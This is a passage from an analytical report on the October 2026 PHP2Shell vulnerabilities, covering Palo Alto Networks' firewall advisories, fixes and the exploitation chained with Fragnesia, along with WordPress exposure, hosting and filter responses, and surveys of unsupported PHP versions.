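The advisory rated the problem 8.7 out of 10 ("high"), with "moderate" urgency. It also listed the PHP project's own score of 9.2 ("critical"), which is for a different attack.

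The severity scale measures how far an attacker can read a system's data (loss of confidentiality), alter that data (loss of integrity) or stop the system from working (loss of availability). PHP's score is based on a high loss of all three. Palo Alto Networks counted a high loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality or integrity. Those values describe an attack that crashes the management interface, not one that runs commands on it.

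The company also rated the attack as easier than PHP did, which raised its score and hid part of the disagreement. PHP assumed a complex attack that works only under certain conditions, while the company assumed a simple one without such conditions. If the company had kept its assumptions but counted all three kinds of damage, its score would have been 9.3.

The low score contradicts the advisory's text, which describes both flaws as ways to execute code. The company did not explain the difference. Its engineers may have been able to crash the interface but not run commands, and scored only what they had seen. They may also have expected the limits that PAN-OS places on its web server to contain an intruder. Both judgments would be understandable on the first day, when even the PHP Foundation had confirmed that one of the flaws could cause a crash but not that it could execute code.

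The score was still a mistake, as the attacks soon showed. The attacker ran commands on the firewalls, planted web shells and stole credentials, compromising both confidentiality and integrity. The company had also marked the attack as impossible to automate, but the attacker used a program to work through a list of 240 firewalls. The "high" label could have delayed patching at organisations that fix "critical" flaws first.

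Known attacks appear to raise Palo Alto Networks' urgency rating more than severity does. The company's *CVE-2026-123633 Portfolio Status* (2026), published on 21 November, scores flaws in the web server NGINX at 9.2 and counts all three kinds of damage, but again gives moderate urgency. Its *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS* gives the highest urgency to a flaw that lets an intruder set up an unauthorised remote connection. That flaw scores only 7.8, but the company lists it as already attacked.

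If the company sets urgency that way, a "moderate" rating fit its method on 21 October, but the rating should have changed a week later, when the company confirmed attacks. Published accounts of that update describe the attacks and the fixed versions, but do not make clear whether the company also raised the urgency or corrected the score.

### Protection while there was no fix

The company's main advice was to restrict the management interface to trusted internal addresses, ideally to a single computer, called a jump box, that administrators must log in to first. The company calculated that using a jump box lowered the severity score from 8.7 to 7.1. The advice was good because owners could follow it within minutes and it kept out anyone attacking from the internet, but it did not stop an intruder who had already taken over a trusted computer inside the network.

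Palo Alto Networks also supplied signatures, patterns that let a firewall recognise and block an attack in its traffic. Some customers received one at 05:21 UTC on 21 October, eight hours before PHP published its fixes. The signature required PAN-OS 12.2.4 and an enhanced version of the company's threat-prevention service. Customers with the standard Advanced Threat Prevention service were due to get their signatures later that day.

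The early signature suggests that the company had received details of the flaws under the embargo, since very little technical information had leaked by then. If so, it had prepared a filter in advance but not a repaired PAN-OS. Because PAN-OS itself ran PHP, the company needed the embargo period to prepare both.

The signatures did not automatically protect the firewall itself. A firewall inspects traffic on its ordinary network ports, but it usually has a separate port for management and does not inspect traffic arriving there. Lakshmanan reports that, for versions still without a fix, the company recommended sending management traffic through an ordinary port instead. The signatures can then work if the owner also sets the firewall to decrypt that traffic, because administrators reach the management interface over an encrypted connection.

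That arrangement could expose the management interface, because an ordinary port that accepts management connections can be reachable from the internet. The owner still had to restrict which addresses could connect. Blocking untrusted addresses from the interface was simpler and more dependable, and it didn't require a subscription.

### The fixes of late October

On 22 October no version of PAN-OS had a fix. By 26 October Palo Alto Networks had fixed some releases in the 11.2, 11.1 and 10.2 branches, according to *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026), a report by the Japanese security news site Security NEXT. The company promised the remaining fixes by 30 October.

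On 29 October, Lakshmanan listed 20 repaired releases across five branches. Fourteen were already available, two were due that day and four the next. There were so many because the company maintains several releases within each branch, so that customers can install a small repair without moving to a new version. Each release needed its own build, which is probably why the fixes arrived in stages.

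By 26 October, Palo Alto Networks had published no fix for its newest branches, 12.1 and 12.2, although 12.2.4 was the version that could receive the early signature. Some customers with older software could therefore repair their firewalls before those who had kept up with new versions.

CISA had told federal civilian agencies to fix the PHP flaws by 29 October, but updates for four PAN-OS releases were not due until the 30th. A federal office running one of those releases could not meet the deadline by installing the update for that release, and had to close the management interface or take the firewall out of service.

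### The confirmation of attacks

On 28 October, a week after the first advisory, Palo Alto Networks changed its statement about exploitation and warned of attacks on exposed management interfaces. The next day Unit 42 confirmed that the attackers were combining PHP2Shell with Fragnesia. Antipov (2026) writes in *Купили защиту от хакеров, получили точку входа*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Unit 42 had checked the attackers' tools independently. This supports Dream's technical account, even if the tools came from the files Dream had found, and it is firmer evidence than Unit 42 had for its withdrawn claim about the European government body.

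Antipov also reports that the company estimated the attacks had affected about 0.02% of its devices worldwide, and that it had contacted the affected customers. That share may amount to more than the 24 firewalls in Dream's files. In 2024 a company representative, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, spoke of "millions" of firewalls and said that fewer than half a percent had a management interface exposed to the internet. The attacker's search in October 2026 found about 19,000 exposed interfaces. If the exposed share was still below half a percent, the company would have at least 3.8 million firewalls in use.

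If 0.02% of firewalls were affected, that would be 200 devices out of one million, or 760 out of 3.8 million. The 24 known victims would make up 0.02% only if the company had about 120,000 devices in use. The estimate may include firewalls that the attacker tried and failed to take over, since the full list of 240 targets is 0.02% of 1.2 million. The company may also have found victims who were missing from Dream's files, perhaps of other attackers. It could clarify this by publishing a number and saying what it counted as "affected". Until it does, 24 is the best-documented number of takeovers but probably shouldn't be treated as the total.

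### The Fragnesia repair

Palo Alto Networks repaired the Linux flaw with new builds for the same 20 releases that had received PHP fixes in October, this time releasing them all together. It announced the builds in its *PAN-SA-2026-0015 Security Bulletin* (2026), which is dated 24 November in its own timeline but was published just after midnight UTC on the 25th.

The bulletin belongs to a series about open-source components. The company labelled it "informational" and gave it no severity score, so an administrator who sorts advisories by severity would have found it at the bottom of the list. But the company also confirmed in the bulletin that attackers had exploited the flaw on its firewalls.

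Palo Alto Networks probably chose the mild label because customers with the October update were already safe from the known attack, which began with PHP2Shell. The company wrote that it knew of no other way to exploit Fragnesia on its products.

This may also explain the delay. Few people have the kind of account on a firewall that Fragnesia requires, so the flaw would have looked almost harmless there before PHP2Shell. That changed for firewalls without the PHP fix after 26 October, when Dream described how the two flaws worked together. Palo Alto Networks built PHP fixes for most of its releases within about a week, then took another four weeks to fix the kernel. Kernel updates need careful testing because a faulty one can stop a firewall from starting, but the company has not said why the kernel fix took that long.

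CISA's deadline for Fragnesia was 31 October, more than three weeks before a repaired version of PAN-OS was available. Until then, federal agencies with these firewalls could block the known attack by installing the PHP fix and closing the interface, but they could not repair Fragnesia itself.

The company's assurance that the October update was enough holds only if attackers have no other way to run commands through PHP. Palo Alto Networks did not say in the bulletin whether PAN-OS is affected by the seven further PHP flaws fixed five days earlier, on 19 November. If any of them affects PAN-OS, an attacker could use it to enter a firewall that has only the October update, and Fragnesia would again provide root access. That is a good reason to install the November update even on a firewall the company describes as protected.

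In its bulletin, Palo Alto Networks gives somewhat conflicting advice to owners who have the October update but still leave the interface open to the internet. In one answer, the company describes everyone with the October update as protected, while in another it tells everyone with an exposed interface to upgrade immediately. These owners should upgrade, since doing so causes only a short interruption and the assurance of protection covers only the known attack. If only trusted internal addresses can reach the interface, the company considers it soon enough to upgrade at the next planned maintenance.

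### How long a prompt customer stayed exposed

The table gives the minimum wait for each update, assuming the customer installed it on the day it appeared. The wait starts with PHP's own release on 21 October for PHP2Shell and with the discoverer's announcement on 13 May for Fragnesia. The figures also depend on the company having finished the PHP fixes by 30 October, as it promised.

| Flaw | Fixed PAN-OS available | Wait for a prompt customer |
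|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, first releases repaired | Between 22 and 26 October | About one to five days |
| PHP2Shell, last releases repaired | 30 October | Nine days |
| Fragnesia, all releases | 24 November | 195 days |

For most of the 195 days, no one is known to have had a way to use Fragnesia on a firewall, so the figure overstates the danger. PHP2Shell made the combined attack possible, and a customer who installed the October fix at once was exposed to it for at most nine days after the disclosure. Anyone who found the PHP flaws before the disclosure could have used the combined attack sooner.

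Nine days was still too long for firewalls whose interface was open to the internet. The attacker struck most of the known victims on 23 and 24 October, when many PAN-OS releases, and perhaps all of them, had no fix. Some of those victims could have prevented the break-in only by restricting access to the interface or disconnecting the firewall. Customers who had restricted the interface to trusted addresses before 21 October were never exposed to this attack from the internet, no matter when they installed the update.

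### What an owner must check besides the update

An owner should first find out whether strangers can reach the management interface. Even when the dedicated management port is closed, the interface can be reached through an ordinary port if an administrator has attached a "management profile", a setting that allows management connections on that port. The XML API, which other programs use to control the firewall, is also affected.

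Palo Alto Networks regularly scans the internet for exposed firewall interfaces, matches their addresses to serial numbers and lists the devices for the customers who own them, according to *CVE-2025-0109*, its advisory from the previous year. This helps owners who don't know about an open port, but a scan can miss a port that was closed that day. An owner can check more reliably by trying to open the interface from a connection outside the organisation.

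The full version number needs checking, because the October and November fixes differ only in its last part. A firewall running 11.1.16-h4, for instance, has the PHP fix but not the Fragnesia fix, which came with 11.1.16-h6. Panorama needs checking too, because the company listed every version of it as affected and the attacker's 25th machine was probably a management server.

The update doesn't remove web shells, and the owners of most of the firewalls Dream identified would have noticed no other damage. If the interface was open to the internet at any time after mid-October, the owner should look for unfamiliar files, unexpected administrator accounts and changed rules. Clean logs are weak reassurance, because an intruder with root access can edit them.

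If there are signs of a break-in, the owner should also replace the passwords, keys and certificates stored on the firewall, including those of any account the firewall uses on the organisation's user directory. The company contacted the customers it knew about, but a firewall may have been broken into even if the company hasn't contacted its owner, because it can warn only about break-ins that it or others have found.

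### Two other PAN-OS flaws of the same weeks

Owners had at least two other serious PAN-OS flaws to deal with in October, and both are easy to confuse with PHP2Shell. A week before the PHP release, Palo Alto Networks patched CVE-2026-0322, which attackers were already using. Kovacs (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Patches PAN-OS Zero-Day Exploited for Remote Code Execution*, describes the exploitation against customers' firewalls as limited. CVE-2026-0322 also leads to root access, but while PHP2Shell requires no login, this flaw requires the attacker to be logged in already and have management access (WindowsForum, *CVE-2026-0322 PAN-OS Root RCE Under Active Exploitation*, 2026).

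The attacks on CVE-2026-0322 were separate from PHP2Shell and are not evidence that anyone was using PHP2Shell on firewalls before the PHP release. The mid-October update did not contain the PHP fix, which did not yet exist for any version of PAN-OS. An owner who installed that update and then read about "the October PAN-OS flaw" might have wrongly thought that no further update was needed.

CVE-2026-111497 is a flaw in software for Brotli, a format for compressing web data. Security NEXT covers it together with PHP2Shell because Palo Alto Networks was releasing updates for both, and the article's headline uses the nickname HTTP2Shell. The site links the flaw to the firewall's inspection of compressed data. If the flaw is there, ordinary traffic passing through the firewall could reach it, and closing the management interface would not block that route. As far as the published account shows,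 none of the attacks Dream described used either flaw.

### Fortinet's and Cisco's responses

Fortinet and Cisco gave less definite answers in the first days. On 22 October, Zorz reports, Fortinet had cleared 12 products and was still checking another 12, while Cisco was checking 31 products and cloud services. Neither had confirmed a vulnerable one. Fortinet declared FortiOS, the operating system of its firewalls, unaffected, so most of its firewall customers could turn to their web servers. Cisco's customers had to wait, and Cisco told them that no workaround existed. Palo Alto Networks had the worst news, but it told its customers on the first day which products were affected and how to protect them. Fortinet rated the PHP flaw critical, which was a better guide than Palo Alto Networks' score of 8.7. A week later, neither Fortinet nor Cisco had reported attacks on its products. For FortiOS,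 the most likely reason is that it does not contain the flaws. The lack of reported attacks is not evidence that either company would have repaired an affected firewall faster than Palo Alto Networks did.

### Attacks on the same interface in 2024 and 2025

Attackers had broken into PAN-OS firewalls through the management interface before. On 8 November 2024, Palo Alto Networks published an advisory about a rumoured flaw and urged customers to restrict access to the interface. SecurityWeek reported that the company at first saw no sign of exploitation, but confirmed attacks a week later. In October 2026, a week also passed between the advisory of the 21st and the warning of the 28th. A manufacturer's statement that it knows of no attacks is therefore a poor reason to wait, especially when the advisory is only a day or two old.

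The 2024 attackers combined two flaws, using CVE-2024-0012 to bypass the login and become administrators, and CVE-2024-9474 to gain further privileges. Unit 42 called the initial campaign Operation Lunar Peek and found that the attackers ran commands and left web shells on a limited number of firewalls. After outside researchers published technical details on 19 November, Unit 42 saw a marked rise in attacks. Some intruders were now installing cryptocurrency miners, which suggests that ordinary criminals had joined in.

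Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for compromised machines, counted about 2,000 hacked firewalls. Palo Alto Networks told SecurityWeek that it believed the real number was smaller but could not give an exact one. Its 2026 estimate of 0.02% also did not include an absolute number that others could check.

In February 2025 attackers found another way past the login, CVE-2025-0108, which let them call certain PHP scripts in the interface without logging in. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw did not by itself allow remote code execution, but after releasing patches on 12 February the company saw attackers combining it with CVE-2024-9474. The combination worked on firewalls whose owners had installed neither the new patch nor the one from the previous year.

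In the October 2026 campaign, attackers again used a new flaw to get in and an older one to gain control. In 2025, owners could already have installed a repair for the older flaw, but in October 2026 Palo Alto Networks had not yet supplied one for Fragnesia. After the 2025 attacks, the company had good reason to expect that someone would find a new way into the interface and look for an old flaw to use with it. Repairing Fragnesia over the summer would not have stopped attackers from entering through PHP2Shell, but it would have denied them this route to root access.

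The company's advice also stayed the same throughout. In *CVE-2025-0111*, Palo Alto Networks again told customers to admit only trusted internal addresses to the management interface and wrote that the "vast majority" already did. That is probably correct, and Antipov notes that internet access to the interface is off by default, so somebody chose to open every exposed firewall. But a small share of millions of firewalls is still thousands, and the attacker found about 19,000 exposed after two years of warnings. More advice is unlikely to persuade the owners who have ignored it so far. The company could make the interface harder to expose, for example by having the firewall refuse management connections from public addresses unless the owner lists each one.

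### Reports of continuing attacks in late November

The Fragnesia bulletin prompted more news reports, several in the present tense. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says attackers are combining the flaws against exposed firewalls. Antipov also describes active exploitation. Industrial Cyber Brief adds that factories often use these firewalls to give engineers and suppliers remote access to plant systems, so a break-in could affect more than office computers.

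These reports are weak evidence of new break-ins. The company wrote in its bulletin only that exploitation "has been observed", without giving dates, and SecurityWeek's example was the 25 servers from October. Both may be describing the October campaign. Attackers probably kept trying, though, because a firewall with an open interface and no October update was still just as vulnerable in November.

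The exploit for PAN-OS was private in October, so few people could use it. In 2024 the attacks spread to a wider group within days after researchers published the details. If the same happens with PHP2Shell on PAN-OS, owners who still haven't installed the October update will have very little time to do so.

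## WordPress sites: many attacks, no confirmed takeover by the end of October

On 30 October, nine days after PHP released its fixes, Arghire reported that PHP2Shell attacks had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no WordPress site. Many people had expected the opposite. Calif's first working attack was against WordPress, and the Wiz team had also run commands on it without logging in.

### Why WordPress was the feared target

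WordPress is free software that anyone can install on a rented server, and estimates of how many sites use it differ widely. CyberInsider's *WordPress releases emergency update for critical wp2shell RCE flaw* puts the number at 500 million, while Eye Security's *wp2shell defenders guide* (2026) estimates more than 200 million live sites. The larger figure may include abandoned sites. Even by the smaller estimate, an attack that worked on one site in a thousand would give criminals 200,000 websites.

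When WordPress itself has a serious flaw, its developers can send an automatic update to most sites. They could not do that for PHP2Shell, because the server's operator installs PHP, not WordPress's developers. In its notice *Your Sites Are Protected Against the PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (2026), Automattic, which runs the hosting service WordPress.com, advises owners whose host manages PHP to ask the host to confirm that it has installed the fix.

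Hosts that have installed the fix may still need to restart PHP, because processes already running keep using the old code, according to CrowdSec. It advises checking the PHP version that the web server reports, since the version on disk may be newer than the one in use.

### How anyone could know that no site had fallen

Arghire's finding must refer to takeovers through PHP2Shell, because criminals regularly break into WordPress sites by other means. On the same day, Arghire (2026), in *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs*, reported attempts to exploit a newly patched flaw in WordPress itself. That flaw also lets attackers run code remotely without logging in. A web shell found on a WordPress site in late October could therefore have had several causes.

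On 26 October CrowdSec wrote that it knew of no publicly confirmed compromise through PHP2Shell anywhere, and that the security firm VulnCheck had reported none either. By then attackers had already run commands on Karimi's decoys, and Dream published its report on the firewalls the same day. A statement that no WordPress site has been compromised depends on what owners, hosting companies and security firms have noticed and chosen to report, and it can go out of date quickly.

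The lack of reports of mass WordPress takeovers is some evidence that none had happened. In July 2026 attackers took over large numbers of sites through two flaws in WordPress itself, together called wp2shell, and security firms were describing the damage within four days. If PHP2Shell had caused a similar wave in October, someone would probably have reported it by the 30th.

Arghire's finding is good evidence against a mass takeover of WordPress sites in the first nine days, but only weak evidence that no site had been taken over, because a single careful intrusion would have been much easier to miss.

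### What the hosting companies did

Automattic published its notice at 16:16 UTC on 21 October, less than three hours after PHP released the fixes. It said that sites on WordPress.com, WordPress VIP, WP Cloud, Pressable and Tumblr were already protected. Stewart (2026) told WordPress.com customers the same evening that they did not need to do anything, in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*.

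Automattic could act this fast because it had been working with PHP's security team before the release. Wiz also thanked it, among other companies, for helping to prepare guidance and protections. The assurance comes from Automattic itself, and "protected" can mean that a host has installed the fixed PHP or only that it blocks known attacks. But the company had the information and staff to do the work in time, so there is little reason to doubt its claim.

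Owners could confuse WordPress.com with the WordPress software. WordPress.com is one hosting service, and most sites that use the software are hosted elsewhere. Automattic's assurance did not cover those sites, whose safety depended on what their own hosts did.

Companies that ran PHP themselves had less time to prepare. Report URI, a service that collects reports of security problems from visitors' browsers, took three protective steps in the hours before the patch. Helme (2026) published these steps in *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* at 10:00 UTC on 21 October so that others could copy them. PHP had scheduled the fix for 14:00 UTC.

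Many smaller organisations leave such work to an outside IT firm. For *PHP Vulnerabilities Exposed*, Mallis (2026) interviewed three such firms in Australia, which were installing updates immediately. Basem Al-Sabri, founder of Netomate, one of the three, said his company was explaining to customers why the updates could not wait the usual one or two weeks. Red Hat, which supplies PHP for many servers, had also published an advisory by 22 October, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*.

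### What web application firewalls could and could not do

Cloudflare switched on its filter rules at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). That was more than ten hours before PHP released the fixes, and it probably explains why Matthew Prince's count of attempts begins when it does.

Cloudflare turned the rules on by default, so the owner of a small site behind Cloudflare did not have to know about PHP2Shell to benefit from them. It also designed them to stop exposed data from reaching an attacker, which helps against the version of the attack that only reads memory. A site owner would otherwise have little chance of noticing that version.

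CrowdSec's rule came later that morning. It had blocked requests from 17 addresses by the time the register entries for the two flaws became public.

A filter protects a website only from traffic that passes through it. The website's server has its own internet address, and if it accepts connections from anyone, an attacker who knows that address can bypass the filter by connecting directly. An operator can prevent this by making the server accept web traffic only from the filter, but customers on shared hosting often can't change that setting.

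A filter can also miss a new variant of an attack if it looks different from the ones the filter's makers prepared for. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged this risk on 27 October by inviting researchers to try to bypass its PHP protections and report how they did it. Filters also don't remove intruders who got in before the filter was switched on.

### Why the attacks on websites failed

Attackers also probed ordinary websites. CrowdSec found that one scanner contacted 726 of the 1,730 filters that blocked PHP2Shell requests between 21 and 25 October. A site still running an old version of PHP during those days probably received at least one suspicious request.

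Most attackers may not have had a working exploit. This explanation has the most direct support, which comes from Sansec's and VulnCheck's checks of the public exploits. CrowdSec says one public exploit got past a standard memory protection, but only on a single PHP release in one set-up. This supports a second explanation, that differences between servers make an attack hard to reuse.

The firewall campaign also supports this second explanation, since about one attack in ten succeeded against a uniform product. But whoever attacked the firewalls was more skilled than most of the people scanning websites, so skill and uniform targets may both have contributed to the difference in results.

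WordPress's own code does not appear to have stopped the attacks, since the researchers at Calif and Wiz succeeded against it after adapting their exploits.

The evidence for early filtering is harder to interpret. Filters blocked a very large number of requests, but most of those would have failed anyway. A fair test would compare similar unpatched sites with and without a filter, and nobody has published one.

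There is only partial evidence that hosts patched quickly. Automattic's statement covers several large platforms, and the Australian firms' accounts are anecdotal. In Censys's count of 22 October, only about 2% of internet-facing PHP services had visibly updated. That figure understates the protection, because one server can host thousands of websites and patched packages from suppliers such as Red Hat can keep an old version number. Still, patching alone can hardly explain why the first day was quiet.

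Eight days later, Arghire reported over 22.6 million potentially affected exposed instances. That is little more than half of the 41 million Censys had counted, but the two surveys may have used different methods, so the totals don't show how many operators had updated.

Either total leaves a great many sites that attackers could still try. If filters and updates had been the main obstacle, attackers would probably have taken over enough of the sites with neither for someone to notice. The lack of reported takeovers suggests that the difficulty of the attack was the main protection for websites in those first nine days. Filters and updates mattered more for the future, because they would still protect a site after someone released a reliable exploit.

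### How the July attacks on WordPress differed

The July attacks help test this explanation, because attackers did take over WordPress sites then. On 17 July the WordPress security team released updates for the two wp2shell flaws. One flaw let a stranger interfere with a site's database, and attackers could combine it with the second flaw to run commands on the server.

Wordfence, which makes a security plug-in for WordPress, dates the first clear attack attempt to 23:42 UTC that same day (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). Over the next two days researchers worked out the flaws from the patch, and exploit code began to circulate. By 21 July the attacks had led to web shells, malicious plug-ins and stolen credentials, according to Field Effect's *WordPress wp2shell attacks escalate following public PoC release* (2026). CanSSOC (2026), a shared security centre for Canadian universities, reported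 on 24 July that several attackers had succeeded and that the later attempts ran commands on arbitrary targets. The wp2shell attacks fit the definition of mass exploitation, but nobody had shown mass exploitation of websites through PHP2Shell.

| | wp2shell, July 2026 | PHP2Shell, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the flaws | WordPress | PHP |
| Versions open to a full takeover | WordPress releases since December 2025 | Nearly all PHP versions since 2012 |
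| Who could repair a site | WordPress, by automatic update | The host or other server operator |
| Reliable public exploit for default settings | Within days | None known by 26 October |
| Takeovers of WordPress sites | Several attackers succeeded within a week | None known by 30 October |

Both pairs of flaws drew millions of attempted attacks, so the number of attempts alone did not indicate which pair had led to takeovers. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts in July. That total covers only customers with Wordfence's paid firewall rule, a small share of its users.

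The July flaws were much easier to exploit than PHP2Shell. The security firm Searchlight Cyber, which discovered them, said that an anonymous attacker could exploit them on a default WordPress installation without plug-ins or special conditions, CyberInsider reports. The flaws were in the logic of WordPress's own code, which is the same on every site running the same release, so an attacker with a working exploit could use it on one site after another with little change. PHP2Shell depends on how a particular server arranges its memory, which can differ even between sites running the same WordPress version.

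This also affected how much time defenders gained when researchers withheld details. Searchlight Cyber at first held back its technical explanation, and Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) left out details for the same reason, but this made little difference because others reconstructed the attack from the patch within two days. In October, researchers again kept their best exploits private, and this time there was still no reliable public substitute five days after the patch.

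People used AI in both cases, so it does not explain the difference in outcome. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* that AI had helped people find the July flaws and turn them into an attack.

The speed of the repair does not explain why the known damage to WordPress sites was smaller in October than in July either. In July the WordPress team started automatic updates on the day of the fix. Eye Security believes that these updates almost certainly saved a very large number of sites, although they did not reliably reach sites whose owners had turned automatic updates off and came too late for those already compromised. In October there was no comparable central update. Two events are too few to separate every cause, but they fit the view that in October the difficulty of the attack protected websites more than the speed of the repair did.

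Many neglected sites were also safe from full takeover through the July flaws, because their WordPress installations had last been updated before December 2025. PHP2Shell affects PHP versions going back to 2012, so a reliable public exploit could reach those sites too, and WordPress could not repair them remotely.

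## Warnings that unpatched websites may stay compromised

By the end of October, nobody had confirmed a takeover of a WordPress site through PHP2Shell, but several security specialists expected the flaws to cause trouble for a long time, mainly on old and neglected systems.

### Who gave the warnings

On 26 October SC Media UK paraphrased John Gallagher of Viakoo, who had also commented on the firewall attacks, as warning that the flaws would have "a very long tail". The term refers to the many small, old or unattended websites and devices that people patch late or never. Gallagher expected that for many months people would keep discovering new ways attackers had used the flaws.

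Three days later he told Greig that for end-of-life devices, which their makers no longer patch, "time is of the essence to get them replaced and off the network". He described the devices as "using PHP2Shell" but presumably meant that they contain PHP.

The security analyst Sanabria, who expected criminals to have a working attack eventually, gave examples of such devices, including a 12-year-old home router, network storage boxes and almost anything else with a web-based control page designed between 2000 and 2015. Sanabria still gave websites priority, and considered the devices low risk as long as untrusted networks could not reach them. This is compatible with the view of Gallagher, who was worried about devices that attackers can find by scanning the internet.

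nabbisen (2026), in *PHP End-of-Life Is a Business Risk*, a post on the blog of the company Reflerd, addressed managers. It describes old PHP as a management problem that can disrupt a business and cost it customers' trust, and not just a technical matter.

These warnings are all forecasts or general advice. None identifies a website that an intruder entered through PHP2Shell and still controlled. Evidence of that would be a web shell on an ordinary site, a log tracing it to a PHP2Shell request, and a sign that it still worked after the update. The nearest published case is the firewall campaign, in which the attacker left web shells on 22 machines and did nothing more with them.

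### Why an old site might stay vulnerable

The warnings start from the fact that some websites stay online with nobody maintaining them. The business may have closed, or the designer who built the site may have moved on, but the hosting contract renews automatically every year and a web server can run for years without attention.

Owners who do look after their sites often put off updating PHP. Censys' June study, *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026), cites complaints on web forums about the work involved and notes that updates can break a site. It adds that PHP's developers assume people upgrade from the previous version, so updating becomes much harder as a site falls several versions behind.

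Many of these sites also run PHP 8.1 or older, which got no official fix in October. Their owners have to move to a newer branch or find a vendor that patches the old one.

A neglected site becomes easier to attack over time because its defences stay the same while attackers learn from each other's work. Kovacs reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (2026) that VulnCheck had bypassed one of the memory protections within two days of the release. An exploit written for the last release of an unsupported branch also doesn't go out of date, because the branch no longer changes.

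The weak point in this step is the attacker's motive, since neglected sites may contain little of value. Someone will quite likely decide that an exploit is worth building for a version as common as PHP 7.4, but that is much less likely for rare versions.

### What an update leaves behind

Updating PHP keeps new intruders out but does not remove one who is already inside. Suppose an attacker breaks into a bakery's website on 25 October and hides a web shell among its files. On 2 November the hosting company installs the fixed PHP. PHP2Shell no longer works against the bakery, but the web shell is an ordinary PHP program that doesn't need the flaw. The fixed PHP runs it whenever the intruder requests it, just as it runs the bakery's own pages. The host sees a patched server, and the owner has no reason to keep looking for an intruder.

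Deleting the web shell may not be enough either. The intruder may have hidden a second one, created an administrator account or set up a scheduled task that restores the file. A backup made on 28 October would contain the web shell too. If the intruder copied the database password, it will keep working until someone changes it.

Attackers have behaved this way with earlier flaws. Computing's *Global surge in attacks exploiting critical PHP flaw* describes how intruders used CVE-2024-4577, a PHP flaw from 2024, to set up long-term access, steal passwords and delete logs.

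Updates can also leave vulnerable code behind. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Command Injection Exploit For PHPUnit before 4.8.28 and 5.x before 5.6.3* concerns PHPUnit, a tool for testing PHP code. Some website modules included it by mistake or for convenience, and two modules for the mailing service Mailchimp exposed more than 25,000 Drupal sites by doing so. The dangerous file could remain on the server even after the owner updated or uninstalled the module.

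These cases make it easy to believe that a compromise can outlast an update, but the warnings are stronger for sites that remain unpatched than for those whose hosts were a week or two late. Without the October update, a site is open to any exploit built later. A site that got the update in early November is still compromised only if an attacker entered before then, and little evidence suggests that many did.

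### How many sites run unsupported PHP

The security firm Modat scanned the internet on 20 October, the day before the release. Its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) reports roughly 4.38 million PHP services on 1.89 million machines. A service here is one program that answers requests from the internet, and a machine can run several.

| PHP branch | Official fixes in October 2026 | Services | Share of all services |
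|---|---|---|---|
| 4.x | No | 112,642 | 3% |
| 5.x | No | 1,354,339 | 31% |
| 7.x | No | 1,640,267 | 37% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | No | 366,474 | 8% |
| 8.2 to 8.5 | Yes | 897,379 | 20% |

About 79% of the services ran a branch without official support. PHP 7.4, whose support ended in 2022, accounted for 878,761 services, nearly as many as the four supported branches combined.

The June study by Censys found a similar pattern among WordPress sites. More than 70% of those that revealed their versions had outdated PHP, and over 20% ran PHP 7.4. Owners were somewhat better at updating WordPress itself, which is easier and partly automatic.

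Both surveys probably overstate the problem, because they rely on servers that show their PHP version, and careful administrators often hide it. Censys could see both version numbers on about 316,500 WordPress sites, roughly half a percent of the 59 million it had found. Because the surveys share this bias, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Unsupported services also aren't always vulnerable to PHP2Shell. Wiz traced the flaws back to PHP 5.4, so the almost 600,000 services that Modat counted on PHP 5.3 or 4.x may not be affected, although software that old has many other known flaws. Some of the remaining services have patches from a supplier.

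Modat counts 1,410,980 machines, or 75%, on unsupported PHP branches. The true share is probably a few points lower, because that figure is the sum of the four older groups and counts a machine running both PHP 5 and PHP 7 twice.

PHP 8.2, the most common supported branch in Modat's data with 343,669 services, stops receiving security fixes on 31 December 2026. If none of those services moved to a newer branch by then, the unsupported share would rise from 79% to 87%.

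### Where the figure of 22.6 million comes from

The figure of 22.6 million potentially affected instances that Arghire reported on 30 October probably came from Censys, which had supplied the earlier count of 41 million. Censys also runs the *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, a public page, updated hourly, that counts PHP services on affected versions. The similar subject and timing support this connection but don't confirm it.

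If Censys produced both numbers, its count fell 45% in eight days, from 41 million to 22.6 million. Updating can't explain most of that fall. If roughly 79% of services run branches with no official fix, the count would have fallen by only about a fifth even if everyone else had updated. The tracker lets users include or exclude services whose PHP version is unknown, and a change in that setting is a better explanation.

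Modat found only about a tenth as many services as Censys reported on the 22nd. Nearly all of Modat's services showed a readable version, so its count leaves out most servers that hide theirs. Censys may also count each website name separately. In June it found 59 million WordPress sites at only about one million internet addresses. A count of sites can therefore be many times larger than a count of machines, and the 22.6 million figure does not represent that many separate computers.

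The word "potentially" reflects several uncertainties. The largest comes from backporting, in which suppliers such as Red Hat patch an old PHP version without changing its main version number. A scanner that reads only the version number a server announces can't distinguish a patched PHP 8.1 from an unpatched one.

*Firefighting PHP2Shell for Agencies at Scale* (Taylor, 2026) discusses the same problem for web agencies, whose clients' sites are spread over many hosts. An agency has to find out which sites look vulnerable, contact the right host for each and allow for backported builds. Since an agency needs to do this much checking even with access to its clients' sites, an outside survey is bound to misclassify some sites.

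The figure also includes sites behind filters and sites on set-ups for which nobody has a working attack, but it leaves out devices that the scanners don't reach or don't recognise as running PHP. It is best read as a rough count of services that somebody should check.

### How quickly operators install updates

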